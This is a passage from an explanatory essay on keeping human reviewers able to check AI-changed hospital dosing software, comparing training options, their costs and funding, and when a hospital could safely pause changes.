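| Paid practice for people without jobs | Moderate, with a few weeks' wages a year | Good, if the cases are recent | Governments or AI suppliers |
| Simulators | High for planes, lower for software | Good for known faults, weaker for surprises | Employers, perhaps sharing one |
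| Planted errors | Low for practice, higher for precise tests | Good, but only for errors someone thought of | Employers or regulators |
| Rotating duty | Moderate, with slower work and more briefings | Very good, because the cases are real | Employers |
| Protected training posts | High, with years of pay and supervision | Very good | Governments or an industry levy |

If a government asked laid-off reviewers to practise for 224 hours a year, as many as reactor operators do, the practice would cost 5,600 dollars per person at 25 dollars an hour. For 10,000 people, that would be 56 million dollars, before paying instructors and preparing cases. Hospitals would have little reason to fund this themselves, as with training juniors.

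A simulator for reviewers could consist of a copy of the dosing program and an archive of old changes whose results the hospital already knows. Gan and Gan cite a review that found simulation with deliberate practice more effective than traditional clinical training for specific skills. But a 2013 NASA study, described in the audit of the FAA, found that pilots' responses to predictable emergencies in training may not carry over well to real flights. Reviewers should therefore not know which of the old changes are dangerous, or how many.

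Airports already plant errors by adding images of fake weapons to X-rays of real luggage, which also makes the search less monotonous. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that people missed 7 percent of targets when half the images contained one, and 30 percent when only one image in a hundred did. The hospital would have to remove every planted error before the change reached patients.

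Planted errors are less useful for tracking a slow decline. Gan and Gan estimate that a test with 100 faulty and 100 sound changes could reveal a large shortage of skill but not the skill lost in a single period. At an hour per change, the test would also take a reviewer five weeks of full-time work. Several hospitals could instead pool their results so that each reviewer checks fewer changes.

With rotating duty, a laid-off reviewer who now drives a van could return for seven days each quarter. The reviewer would work on real cases and stay familiar with the current program. An experienced colleague would have to check the reviewer's decisions at first, and the hospital might prefer one full-time employee to several people who each need a briefing.

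Only protected training posts produce new experts. In the earlier example, the hospital lost 60,000 dollars a year on each junior once AI could do the junior's work. At that rate, the 430 trainees would cost about 26 million dollars a year, though they would become more useful as they learned. American taxpayers already pay hospitals billions of dollars a year through Medicare towards training doctors. Britain has funded apprenticeships with a 0.5 percent levy on large employers' payrolls. A payroll levy would raise less as AI replaced staff, so a levy on AI spending might be more dependable.

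### Stopping when nobody can check

A hospital needs a smaller reserve if it can wait safely. When its checking tool fails, it could keep using the last approved version of the dosing program and postpone all changes. This might do almost no harm for a few days. But if the program has a security hole or the children's ward has just switched to new pumps, postponing the change may be more dangerous than making it.

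Stopping the whole program is harder, because pharmacists would have to calculate doses by hand. They could do this only if they had kept up that skill.

Regulators sometimes stop a service when they can't be sure it is safe. American authorities grounded the 737 MAX for 20 months after its second crash. The grounding was easier to sustain because airlines had other planes to fly. Japan had fewer good alternatives when it shut down its nuclear reactors after the Fukushima accident. In *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (2019), Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi estimated that the resulting rise in electricity prices led people to heat their homes less, which caused more deaths than the accident.

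A pause also depends on someone noticing that the checks no longer work. An outage is obvious, but a checking tool can keep approving changes after the program has changed too much for the tool to recognise the errors. Gan and Gan recommend testing the tool regularly on new cases from current work. The hospital would also need to decide in advance which test results should trigger a pause and who can order one, and its pharmacists would need to practise working without the program.
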